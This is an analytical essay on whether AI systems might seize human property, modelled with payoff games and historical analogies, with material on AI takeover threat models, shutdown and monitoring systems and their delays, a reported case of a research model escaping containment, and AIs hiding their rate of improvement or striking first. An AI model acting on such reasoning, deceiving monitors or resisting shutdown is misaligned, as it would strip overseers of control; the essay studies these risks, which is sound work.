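Which of these situations humans would face probably depends on what the AI systems wanted to take. A system that already ran a power station's controls or managed a company's accounts might be able to seize them alone. The owners would then be in the position of a buffer state. A single system would probably find it harder to take over a government or an army, particularly if others were watching, and humans might benefit from the conspirators' distrust of each other. But a system could also use what it had seized alone to gain the power to take the rest.

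Unlike buffer states, humans are not endangered by their location. They can decide which AI systems run their machines, and can avoid giving any one system sole control of something it might want. For instance, they could require two systems from different developers to approve any large transfer of money, so that neither could take the money alone. This helps only if the two systems cannot make a deal, and they could build the trust to make one through a few transfers that each could reverse later.

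### When one system does not hold back

Even if nine out of ten AI systems respected human property, the tenth could take whatever it was able to seize alone, unless the others stopped it. The nine might also start taking property themselves to keep the tenth from getting it.

The other parties can stop one AI from taking resources only if they have enough combined power. If two AIs have power 5 and 7 and humans have 1, the weaker AI and humans have only 6 together, so they would lose to the stronger AI. If three AIs have power 5, 5.2 and 5.5, the other parties have about twice the power of any single AI. They could stop it if they acted together, preferably before it had taken enough to change the balance.

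They must also be willing to pay for it. Suppose stopping the theft of a power station would cost 4 units, and two AI systems would each lose 3 units in trade if the theft succeeded. Neither would gain by acting alone. Both would gain if they split the cost equally, but each would gain more if the other paid all of it, so they might argue until it was too late to stop the theft.

States have had the same difficulty enforcing the norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Western response was fairly weak, and Fazal thinks this probably encouraged Vladimir Putin to go further. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other countries sent weapons and imposed severe sanctions but did not fight Russia directly. Fazal wrote that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third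 world war. AI systems that wanted to protect human property might make a similar judgement about a rival powerful enough to do them serious damage.

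## What humans could do to AI systems that took from them

If no AI system would defend human property, humans would have to deter theft themselves. The term *k* in the condition for leaving a holding alone is the loss a system expects from human resistance. It depends on how badly humans could hurt the system and on whether they would do it, since resisting would usually hurt them too.

### Trade, theft and punishment

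*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models the problem as a two-move game. An AI that cares nothing for humans wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, humans can accept the loss, or they can pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing power, or cut off its internet access.

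Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to its owners and 10 to the AI, and the market price is 6.

| | AI | Humans, if punishing is cheap | Humans, if punishing is dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI buys** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **AI steals, humans accept it** | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| **AI steals, humans punish** | −6 | −2 | −8 |

The threat of punishment deters theft if punishment would leave the AI worse off than buying, and if humans would lose less by punishing than by accepting the theft. Both conditions hold when humans would lose 2 by punishing and 5 by accepting the theft, so the AI expects to be punished and buys instead. If punishing would make humans lose 8, the AI can expect them to accept the theft, so it steals, even though the punishment would hurt it just as much. It would also steal, however determined humans were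 to punish it, if the worst they could do was impose a small fine that left it with 6, still better off than buying.

Punishment takes the AI from 10 to −6, so k is 16 times the AI's estimate of the chance of punishment. An unpunished theft gains the AI 10, which is 6 more than the 4 it would gain by trading. The AI therefore trades if it puts the chance of punishment above 6 in 16, or 37.5 per cent.

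Thompson points out that humans might sensibly put up with some theft, as societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If humans lost 5 units by allowing a theft and 8 by punishing it, they would allow every theft and lose 50 units over ten thefts. Humans who looked ahead would accept the extra loss of 3 units to punish the first theft if that prevented even one more. Thompson's game has a single round, so it leaves out this reason to punish.

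The game also assumes that humans get the zinc back. If the AI has already turned it into paperclips, humans lose 5 whatever they do, and another 2 if they punish. In a single round, a threat to punish is then not credible, even if punishing would harm humans only slightly. Threats should therefore protect a power station, which a thief has to hold and run for years, better than they protect anything a thief can use up in a day.

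### What AI systems run on

Humans hold what AI systems run on, which is one reason to expect them to do better than the peoples of 1493. But withholding something works only if the other side cannot get it elsewhere and runs out first. The Taíno held food that the newcomers needed, and Spanish chroniclers reported that in the mid-1490s the people of Hispaniola stopped planting to starve the colonists out. The colonists went hungry, but ships brought them supplies from Spain, and the famine killed a great many Taíno.

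AI systems have nowhere else to run for now. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes systems that need power, cooling, water and optical networks, at sites that each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. Such a site would be hard to move or hide. The times below are rough guesses at how soon losing each thing people control would affect a system.

| What people hold | Who holds it | How soon a system would feel its loss |
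|---|---|---|
| Permission to run | AI companies and cloud providers | Seconds to hours |
| Electricity and cooling | Utilities and data-centre owners | Minutes, or a day or more with backup generators |
| Network connections | Telecoms and cable companies | Minutes to hours |
| Repairs and spare parts | Technicians and their employers | Weeks to months |
| New chips | A few manufacturers, mostly in East Asia | Months to years |

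Only the quick methods could interrupt a theft, but the slow ones could still deter it. A stolen power station is worth less to a system that can't replace its chips when they wear out.

The best recent evidence on the quick methods comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company described *Control Room*, a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the software running the models checks for permission whenever a job needs output, and blocks the request once someone has ordered a stop. It also blocks every request if Control Room breaks down.

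The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models got past the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A perfect 35-second switch would have removed most of that delay, but the model would still have had about 15 minutes before anyone knew about the breach.

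OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. A leading company therefore halted its most valuable research for eleven days over an incident that did little direct harm, which is fairly good evidence that people will give something up to keep control.

This case is weaker evidence about a system that had planned a theft. The model was running on its developer's own machines, where the developer could stop it. OpenAI's Control Room would not reach a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor that watches frontier training and can order a stop is also an AI model, so humans who rely on it can stop another AI quickly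 only as long as the monitor reports honestly.

### When switching off hurts the owner

Shutting down an AI system also hurts the people who use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation might keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. If a region's hospitals, banks and water companies all ran on one system, stopping it over some stolen zinc would do far more harm than the theft. Humans would be in the right-hand column of Thompson's game, and k would be close to zero even though the switch worked perfectly.

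Backup systems, people who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for switching over would all reduce what humans lose by stopping. Suppose they cut the loss from punishing the AI from 8 to 4. Accepting the theft means a loss of 5, so the threat would be credible again and the AI would buy its zinc. The backups would deter theft without being used, but people might then be tempted to cut their funding.

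Rivalry among AI systems could help humans punish one that stole from them. Its customers could move their work to a competitor, and the switch might disrupt them for little more than a few weeks. The competitor might refuse to take them, though, if the systems had already agreed how to divide human property and it expected a share.

### Many hands on the switch

Thompson treats humans as one player, but the company that could stop an AI system will often not be the victim. Suppose a system takes 5 from a town, and stopping the system would cost the company that runs it 8 in lost business. The company loses nothing from the theft, so it will act only if a government, a court or its customers would make inaction cost it more than 8.

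Competition makes it harder for a company to act against its AI systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other laboratories kept to similar standards. After OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic has since delayed training new frontier models by six weeks, but says the delay was not due to any safety incident. Each company was making its own decisions, so a punishment that needed all of them to act together would have had to wait for an agreement.

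Dividing control of an AI system's supplies among several people can make it easier or harder to punish the system for theft, depending on whether the suppliers can replace one another. Suppose a system depends on five suppliers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of cutting it off after a theft, independently of the others. If each supplies something different that the system cannot do without, the chance that it loses at least one of them is about 83 per cent. If all five supply the same thing, such as space in a data centre, the system loses its supply only if they all refuse, which has a chance of about a quarter of 1 per cent. Humans can therefore punish a system more easily by withholding things that few people make, such as advanced chips, than by withholding things that many people sell.

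A government that considered an AI system essential to its security might keep supplying it after every other country had stopped, especially if the victims lived abroad.

### How long AI systems would need people

Humans will lose most of this power if AI systems come to run their own supply chains. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for this, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI developments, thinks AI systems could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she explains that the systems would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to work in all of them, so that if a plague killed all humans, they could keep going and repair whatever broke.

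In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra expects AI systems to surpass the best human experts in the early 2030s at anything a person can do remotely on a computer. She expects them to then use human labour to build robot bodies for themselves. Within another year or two, they might be making chips, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without people.

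Lee thinks self-sufficient AI could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. He points to robots and self-driving cars, which have arrived more slowly than people expected. Cotra replies to such comparisons that large models and a great deal of data are now advancing robotics, as they have language models. The engineers who struggled with self-driving cars in the 2010s also had no AI systems to help with their research. Lee's comparison is therefore less persuasive about designing robots than about building them, because concrete still has to set and factories still need permits.

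*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how the time needed to build power supplies, cooling and data centres could hold back AI even when its software was ready. In one illustration, the computing capacity that this infrastructure can support grows by 25 per cent a year, so a tenfold increase would take about ten years, however much the software improved. AI systems could try to build faster, but at first they would need people to do the work.

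People might gladly help build the machines that would make it pointless for humans to threaten a strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that humans will help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, using designs from AI systems and possibly working under their management. After that, machines could extract materials, assemble more robots, and build factories and power plants on their own. Each worker would have a good reason to help build the first robots, since someone else would take the job otherwise.

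An AI system could safely take from humans before it was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. It could defy most of humanity while relying on a few thousand technicians, as long as they kept working for it. But even a self-sufficient system, which could survive everyone's death, might lose a war with humans, who could bomb its factories. So k could fall sharply before AI systems became self-sufficient, and it might not fall to zero afterwards.

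*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers AI systems that build their own industry in space. For a long time they would mine bulk materials locally but import complex parts from Earth, and they would benefit from good relations with the human economy. But they would aim to need those imports less and less, so humans could infer little from years of good behaviour about how such a system would act once it no longer depended on them.

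In the zinc example, if humans today had a 90 per cent chance of punishing a theft successfully, k would be 14.4. Adding the 4 that the AI would lose in trade gives 18.4, well above the 10 it could steal. If the chance later fell to 20 per cent, k would be 3.2 and the total would be 7.2, so the AI would steal even though its aims had not changed.

### Why a threat might end in a fight

Humans and AI systems would usually both gain by settling instead of fighting, just as rival AI systems would. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war to ask when they would fail to settle. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning all the resources, and war would destroy a fifth of them. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

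A peaceful division no longer works if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would hold out for more than 56 per cent, and no division could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems. They have never fought before, tests of AI ability are little help in predicting who would win a war, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not believe it could win. Each side might also bluff. If an AI system underestimated how quickly humans could cut its power, that threat would not deter it, and it would discover its mistake only after the conflict had harmed both sides.

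The growth of AI creates a different problem. Suppose there are two rounds, with one unit of resources to divide in each, and the winner of a war in the first round takes what is left of both. War again destroys a fifth of the resources. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first round but only a 20 per cent chance in the second. If they fight in the first round, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 units. If they make peace, the AI will need to offer them only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second round. Even if it gave them everything in the first, they would end up with only 1.16, so they would do better to fight.

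Both sides would be better off if the AI gave humans all of the first unit and half of the second. Humans would get 1.5 instead of 1.28, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. But once the second round came, nothing would make the AI keep its promise to share the second unit. An AI that understood this might hide how fast it was improving, or strike first.

Goldstein notes that an off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because whoever gives way on it becomes weaker in every later negotiation. For example, a system that had seized a power station might offer to return it if humans removed the system's off-switch. Humans would regain the station but have no means of keeping it if the system tried to take it again. Seizing the station could also weaken humans' bargaining position if it supplied the system's own data centre, because they could no longer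 punish the system by cutting off that power.

Goldstein also worries about how far a fight would go. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, both sides get 0.4 if they limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that shows restraint alone gets 0, while the other gets 0.3. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Even if humans meant only to cap a system's electricity, it could take the cap as the start of an attempt to destroy it.

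Goldstein's remedies include better measurements of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and published "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, in which each human city might correspond to a particular computing cluster. Goldstein is considering AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He accepts that the model does not apply to systems so much stronger that they would lose almost nothing by fighting humans, in which case k would be negligible.

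### Ethiopia after Adwa

Ethiopia successfully defended itself while European powers were dividing up Africa. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. Italy claimed that the treaty made Ethiopia its protectorate, but Menelik denied this. He had been buying modern rifles from European suppliers, including the Italians. By the time Italy went to war in 1895, Ethiopia was able to resist, but Italy didn't believe it. Italy sent roughly 40,000 men against an Ethiopian force at least twice that size, and Menelik's army destroyed the main Italian force at Adwa in March 1896.

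The victory changed how Europeans treated Ethiopia, which had been a candidate for division. In October 1896 Italy cancelled the disputed treaty and recognised Ethiopia as independent, and within about a year Britain and France had signed treaties with it as an equal. In its 1897 treaty, Britain also ceded to Ethiopia large areas where Somalis lived, without asking the Somalis, whom it was legally bound to protect.

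On 13 December 1906 Britain, France and Italy signed an agreement on their interests in Ethiopia. Britain wanted to protect the headwaters of the Nile, France the railway from Djibouti, and Italy the land behind its colonies in Eritrea and Somalia. They promised to preserve Ethiopia's independence, but also agreed on how to protect these interests if that independence collapsed. Emperor Menelik had no part in the negotiations. He thanked the three governments for telling him and replied that their arrangement could not limit his authority.

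Beating Italy had therefore won Ethiopia standing and let it keep its territory, but had not given it a say in the division. For almost thirty years the division was largely not carried out, because acting on it would have meant another war. By 1935 Italy had aircraft and poison gas, and Ethiopia had little defence against either. Italy invaded that October and took the capital the following May.

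Other countries could still have stopped the invasion by withholding something Italy needed. The League of Nations, which Ethiopia had joined in 1923, imposed economic sanctions but left out oil. Britain and France feared driving Italy into a wider war, and the United States, a major oil producer, was not a member. Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week.

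## What humans are worth as trading partners

An AI system that humans could not punish might still leave their property alone if it earned more by trading with them than by taking the property. In the condition for leaving a holding alone, *t* is the value of the trade that a system would lose by taking that holding.

Suppose an AI system gains *e* each year from trade with a town, and values each year's gain at a fraction *δ* of the same gain a year earlier. If the trade continued forever, it would be worth *e* + *δe* + *δ*²*e* + ... = *e*/(1 − *δ*). The system could instead seize the town's property for a single gain of *S*, but the town would never trade with it again. Trade is the better choice if *e*/(1 − *δ*) is greater than *S*. With *e* = 1, *δ* = 0.95 and *S* = 15, trade is worth 1/0.05 = 20, which is more than the gain from seizure. If the town's goods became half as useful to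 the system, *e* would fall to 0.5, trade would be worth only 10, and seizure would be the better choice.

The system can also trade now and seize later. A seizure next year is worth 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 in today's terms, so the system loses 0.75 by waiting a year and comes out ahead if that year's trade is worth more. If trade were worth 1 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, the system would trade for ten years and then take everything. If there were a one in ten chance that a rival system would seize the property within the year, the expected loss from waiting would rise to about 2.2, and trade worth 1 a year would no longer protect the town.

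### When humans cannot punish

In Thompson's game about zinc, humans could deter theft by punishing it. He then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong for this to work.

Suppose first that people can leave. Other AI systems, as strong as the local one, control the neighbouring territories, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The local AI can buy the zinc, take all of it, or skim, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people move production away for good.

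In an example with invented numbers, taking everything brings the AI 10 in the first year and 5 in each later year, while skimming brings 7 every year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, skimming is worth 7/0.05 = 140 and taking everything is worth 10 + (0.95 × 5/0.05) = 105, so the AI skims. In general, the AI skims when δ(S − *s*) is at least S − *m*, where S is the first-year gain from taking everything, *s* is what the AI can take in each later year, and *m* is the yearly gain from skimming. In this example, it skims if δ is 0.6 or more.

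The AI takes some of people's zinc every year but leaves them enough to carry on. It never pays, because Thompson assumes that robbery is more profitable than buying even when only the people who stay behind can be robbed. He also assumes that the neighbouring AI would take less than the local one. Leaving would be pointless if the systems had agreed not to compete for people, and it doesn't help anyone whose wealth is a field or a power station, which they can't take with them.

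Suppose people cannot leave. An AI that took everything would give them little reason to produce zinc next year, so a patient one would tax them instead. The condition is the same, except that output falls because people give up rather than leave. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory gains from its prosperity. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to invest. But people have no moves of their own in this version of the game. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, education and medical care as far as they raised output, so people would get a share of what they produced but no voice or standing.

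Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because backups let them live indefinitely. But patience also depends on whether a system expects to keep its territory. If it saw a 50% chance each year of losing that territory to a rival or to a replacement built by its own developer, its δ would be at most 0.5, and with the numbers above it would take everything immediately.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many systems have weak control over the same area. People decide first how much to produce. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet produced. Once people have produced and delivered what they owe, they have no surplus left to steal. The AI pays in advance if β is at least I/E. Here β is the value it puts on a later delivery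 compared with an immediate one, I is its gain from ignoring people and doing something else, and E is its gain from the trade. If I is 3 and E is 4, β must be at least 0.75. The model comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but his own payoffs for this case suggest the opposite. A patient AI pays the full price, which is the best result for people in any of his games, while an impatient one leaves them at subsistence. Nobody has to organise a strike, because anyone who produced a surplus alone would lose it. The weak point is the assumption that the AI would ignore people who had nothing to steal, since it might want the land they live on.

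### Giving AI systems something to lose

Thompson's stronger systems need no permission from anyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider systems of roughly human ability, which humans might still defeat. They argue that present law pushes the two sides towards war. A company owns its AI systems, so if one of them has aims of its own, the company gains by retraining or replacing it, and the authorities would back the company. A system that expected this would want to strike first. The payoffs are illustrative:

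| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | both get 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | both get 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

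Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, since the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each side gains a payoff of 3 from every deal, after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack.

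That count leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would just mean more deals were necessary, but it could also make the target unreachable. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, all future deals together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the system would have to value next year's gains at more than about 80 per cent of this year's, which seems easy enough. With one deal a year, it would have to value them at more than 99.94 per cent.

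Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, because it gets nothing if it is caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them freely. Humans would be giving something up, so this would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

The proposal depends on AI systems having a use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system could gain by buying resources from people, but only until people had sold them. After that, people would need to sell their labour. They also suggest a law forbidding AI systems to improve at certain tasks that people still do more efficiently. This would keep people useful by limiting what AI systems can do, and a country that enforced it alone would probably fall behind the others.

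### Comparative advantage

People might have work to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein, drawing on the economist Noah Smith, imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. Suppose one of its chips can either find 100 primes in an hour or, by controlling a robot, repair 10 servers. A person can find 1 prime or repair 2 servers in an hour. The AI is 100 times better at finding primes but only 5 times better at repairs, so the person has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, meaning that the person gives up fewer primes per repair than the AI does. An hour of human repairs saves 12 minutes of chip time, in which the AI can find another 20 primes. The AI gains from hiring the person if providing the pay takes less than those 12 minutes of chip time, and the person gains if the pay is worth more to them than an hour's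 effort.

Now suppose that better robots let each chip repair 500 servers an hour. The AI is now 250 times better than the person at repairs and still 100 times better at finding primes, so the person's comparative advantage is now in finding primes. The two can still trade, but an hour of the person's work now saves the AI only 36 seconds of chip time.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that the 36 seconds an hour of human work saves the AI will cover the resources needed to keep the person alive. Suppose that the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run a chip for three minutes. When an hour's work saved 12 minutes, the AI gained by keeping the person alive. When it saves 36 seconds, the AI loses 2 minutes and 24 seconds for every hour the person works. The AI would still gain by trading with a person who was already being supported, but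 it would gain more by using the land and energy itself.

Whether AI systems would gain from trading with humans depends largely on what the systems are short of. Salib and Goldstein note that people need energy but not advanced chips. A system short of chips could trade energy to people at little loss to itself, whereas a system short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable system would build fusion reactors and so be short of chips instead. It might, but only if building reactors took fewer resources than seizing existing power stations.

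### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025) models wages in an economy where computers could do any job, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In *We Won't be Missed*, he finds that computers would eventually do all the work that growth depends on. People might keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. But nobody could earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. The 36 seconds of chip time limited the repairer's pay in the same way.

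Wages would stop rising while the economy kept growing, so labour's share of total income would fall towards zero. Restrepo quotes estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in a hundred trillion trillion of total computing power.

A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo argues that average wages would end up higher than before, as long as computing power and human skill were the only scarce things. If wages fell below their old level, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. But they would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that people also own land and other scarce things, so wages and rents together would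 still rise, though this is reassuring only if people keep what they own.

Other economists disagree about whether wages would fall, and how quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Matthew Barnett's estimate that the chance of wages dropping below subsistence is roughly one third within 20 years and two thirds within a century. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is more hopeful. It suggests that people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time, because seeing, moving and handling objects may take far more computing power than mathematics does. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the outcome depends on the balance between two effects of AI, which shrinks the range of tasks that need people but makes people more productive at the tasks that remain.

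Wages have so far not fallen along with labour's share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrial countries it studied. But people still do much of the work in those countries, so the finding is weak evidence about an economy that could run without them.

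High wages would not protect people's property. An employer that pays a worker as much as a replacement would cost loses nothing if the worker leaves. In Restrepo's limiting case, the owners of computing power earn the same whether or not anyone else works, so e from human labour is zero. A system that paid people less than their replacement cost would have more to lose by driving them away, so workers who won better pay would lose some of their protection.

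### The Open Door in China

At the end of the nineteenth century, several strong powers wanted to trade with China, and none had much to fear from its army, which Japan had defeated in 1895. In 1897 and 1898 Germany, Russia, Britain and France took leases on Chinese harbours and claimed spheres of interest inland, where each expected its own firms to get preference. Many people thought a partition like Africa's would follow.

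The United States had no sphere of influence in China and feared losing access to Chinese customers. In September 1899 its secretary of state, John Hay, began asking the other powers to let everyone trade on equal terms inside their spheres. Chinese officials would collect the same tariff on everyone's goods, and no power would charge foreigners more than its own citizens for harbours or railways. Most governments agreed on condition that the others did, but Russia was evasive. Hay, who had not consulted China, announced in March 1900 that they had all accepted.

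That summer, the Boxer movement besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the Chinese court's support, and eight powers sent troops. Hay then told the other governments that the United States wanted to keep China's territory and administration intact. The troops took Beijing in August, but the powers left the dynasty on the throne. In 1901 they made it promise to pay 450 million taels of silver, with interest, over 39 years. To be paid, they now needed a Chinese government that could collect taxes, much as Thompson's trapped humans have to stay productive enough to be worth taxing.

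China kept its formal independence and most of its territory, partly because of trade. Ruling several hundred million people would also have been very expensive, and each power worried about what the others would gain from a partition. Hay's policy, known as the Open Door, committed nobody to defend China. Late in 1900 Hay's own government asked about a naval base on the coast of Fujian, and Japan cited his policy in response. Russia occupied Manchuria during the Boxer crisis and stayed until 1905, when it lost a war with Japan fought largely on Chinese soil. Japan then took over Russia's lease and railway in southern Manchuria.

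In 1922 nine countries, including China and Japan, signed a treaty upholding the Open Door policy. Japan seized all of Manchuria anyway, starting in 1931, and the United States refused to recognise the conquest but did nothing to reverse it.

China therefore kept a large share, though it had no say in 1899 and nobody would fight for its standing. It also had to hold its tariffs to about 5 per cent under treaties dating from the 1840s, and equal access meant that every power enjoyed that low rate.

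### Holdings that need their owners

Merchants who wanted to sell cloth all over China needed peace, customers with money and officials who kept the ports running. Japan also wanted Manchuria's coal, railways and farmland, which it could exploit under military occupation. The Open Door policy gave the least protection to what an occupier could use without the owners' consent.

The same difference would matter to an AI system. Suppose a chip factory is worth 20 to the system if the staff work willingly and 4 if they leave, because much of what they know is not written down. Suppose also that a solar farm is worth 20 with its owner's help and 19 without it. Seizing the factory would gain the system 4, and seizing the farm would gain it 19. In the condition for leaving a holding alone, the loss of the staff can count as either a smaller V or a larger t, but not both.

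An AI most needs people's cooperation to get work they have not yet done, which is why Thompson's AI has to pay for it in advance, and least needs it to take land, minerals and installed chips. A company share is less safe than it looks, because its value depends on courts and registrars recognising the owner, and a system that controlled the register could transfer the share without the owner's help. People who lived on rents and dividends would own mostly land, machines and shares, which an AI could take with little cooperation from them.

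Salib and Goldstein cite a case in which trade between unequal neighbours had lasting effects. The economist Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today. He traces this to medieval ports where Muslim merchants had trading connections across the Indian Ocean through the pilgrimage to Mecca. Their Hindu neighbours could not copy those connections or take them over by robbing the merchants.

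AI systems might be able to copy almost anything people know how to do. A system that watched the factory staff long enough could learn to run the factory without them, which would raise its gain from seizing the factory from 4 towards 20. The system might also force the staff to work.

People could try to make their property harder to use without them. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy things AI systems valued if those systems seized power, though it could also go off by mistake. A milder version would be a power station that shut down unless its owners renewed a code every week. An AI system that seized the station would gain little from it until it broke the code. But the code would not protect the land from a system that wanted to clear the site and build something else.

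## Whether rival AI systems would go on competing for human trade

Sellers do best when several buyers want what they have. Suppose a plot of land is worth 2 to its owner and 10 to each of two AI systems. If the systems bid against each other, each keeps raising its offer as long as it would still gain by winning, so the price ends up close to 10. But suppose they agree that only one of them may buy land in that district and only the other may buy in the next. The owner can then sell to one system or keep the land. Since any price above 2 is better than keeping it, the system may be able to buy it for little more than 2.

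Either way, the land goes to a system that values it at 10, and the sale creates a gain of 8. Competition gives nearly all of that gain to the owner, but an *exclusive zone*, an area where only one rival may deal with the inhabitants, can give nearly all of it to the buyer. Two systems that each buy one plot a year would therefore both profit by agreeing on zones, even if neither got more land. The owner would keep full title and the right to refuse, and would lose only the other system's offer.

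Even in an exclusive zone, the price depends on how many owners have land to sell. The system would rather pay 9 than go without the land, so an owner who held out might get 9. But a sole buyer often faces many owners. If a hundred people in the district had such plots and the system needed only fifty, they would undercut one another until the price fell to about 2. They could not trade with a neighbouring AI instead, as people do in Thompson's model, if that AI kept to its own zone.

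### The only lawful buyer of Native land

The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that exclusive buying rights helped the United States take a continent cheaply. He examines *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the 1823 case in which Chief Justice Marshall explained the discovery rule, which kept European powers from buying land in a region another had claimed. The rule did not stop a power's own subjects from bidding against each other, and France sometimes let its colonists buy directly from Native owners. But Massachusetts banned private purchases in 1634, and almost every other English colony passed a similar law. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban for the whole country, which left the federal government as the only lawful buyer.

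Kades illustrates the effect with two buyers and two tracts of land. Settlers will pay $3 an acre for either tract. The buyers can get the land for 2 cents an acre if they don't bid against each other, but must pay $1 if they do. For tracts of one acre, the profits are:

| | B holds back | B bids |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A $2.98, B $2.98 | A $0, B $4 |
| **A bids** | A $4, B $0 | A $2, B $2 |

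Each buyer does better by bidding, whatever the other does, so both bid and the owners get a dollar an acre. If a law makes the government the sole buyer, the two can no longer bid against each other, and the owners get 2 cents an acre.

Kades took the 2 cents from the historical record. The United States usually paid less than that per acre east of the Mississippi and charged settlers about $2. Administrative costs explain little of the difference. Up to the War of 1812, the government spent about $90,000 on surveys, salaries and commissioners in Indiana, roughly what one land office there took in during its first five months. But the $1 is an assumption. Nobody observed what the land would have sold for under open bidding, so the example shows how the ban could have lowered prices but not by how much.

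Better evidence shows that people at the time understood what competition would do. When Benjamin Franklin proposed national control of dealings with Native nations, one of his main reasons was to avoid rivalry between the colonies. Native leaders understood it too, and in 1793 they told American commissioners that they had never given anyone an exclusive right to buy their land and could sell to whomever they pleased. But American courts refused to recognise the title that an outside buyer would have received.

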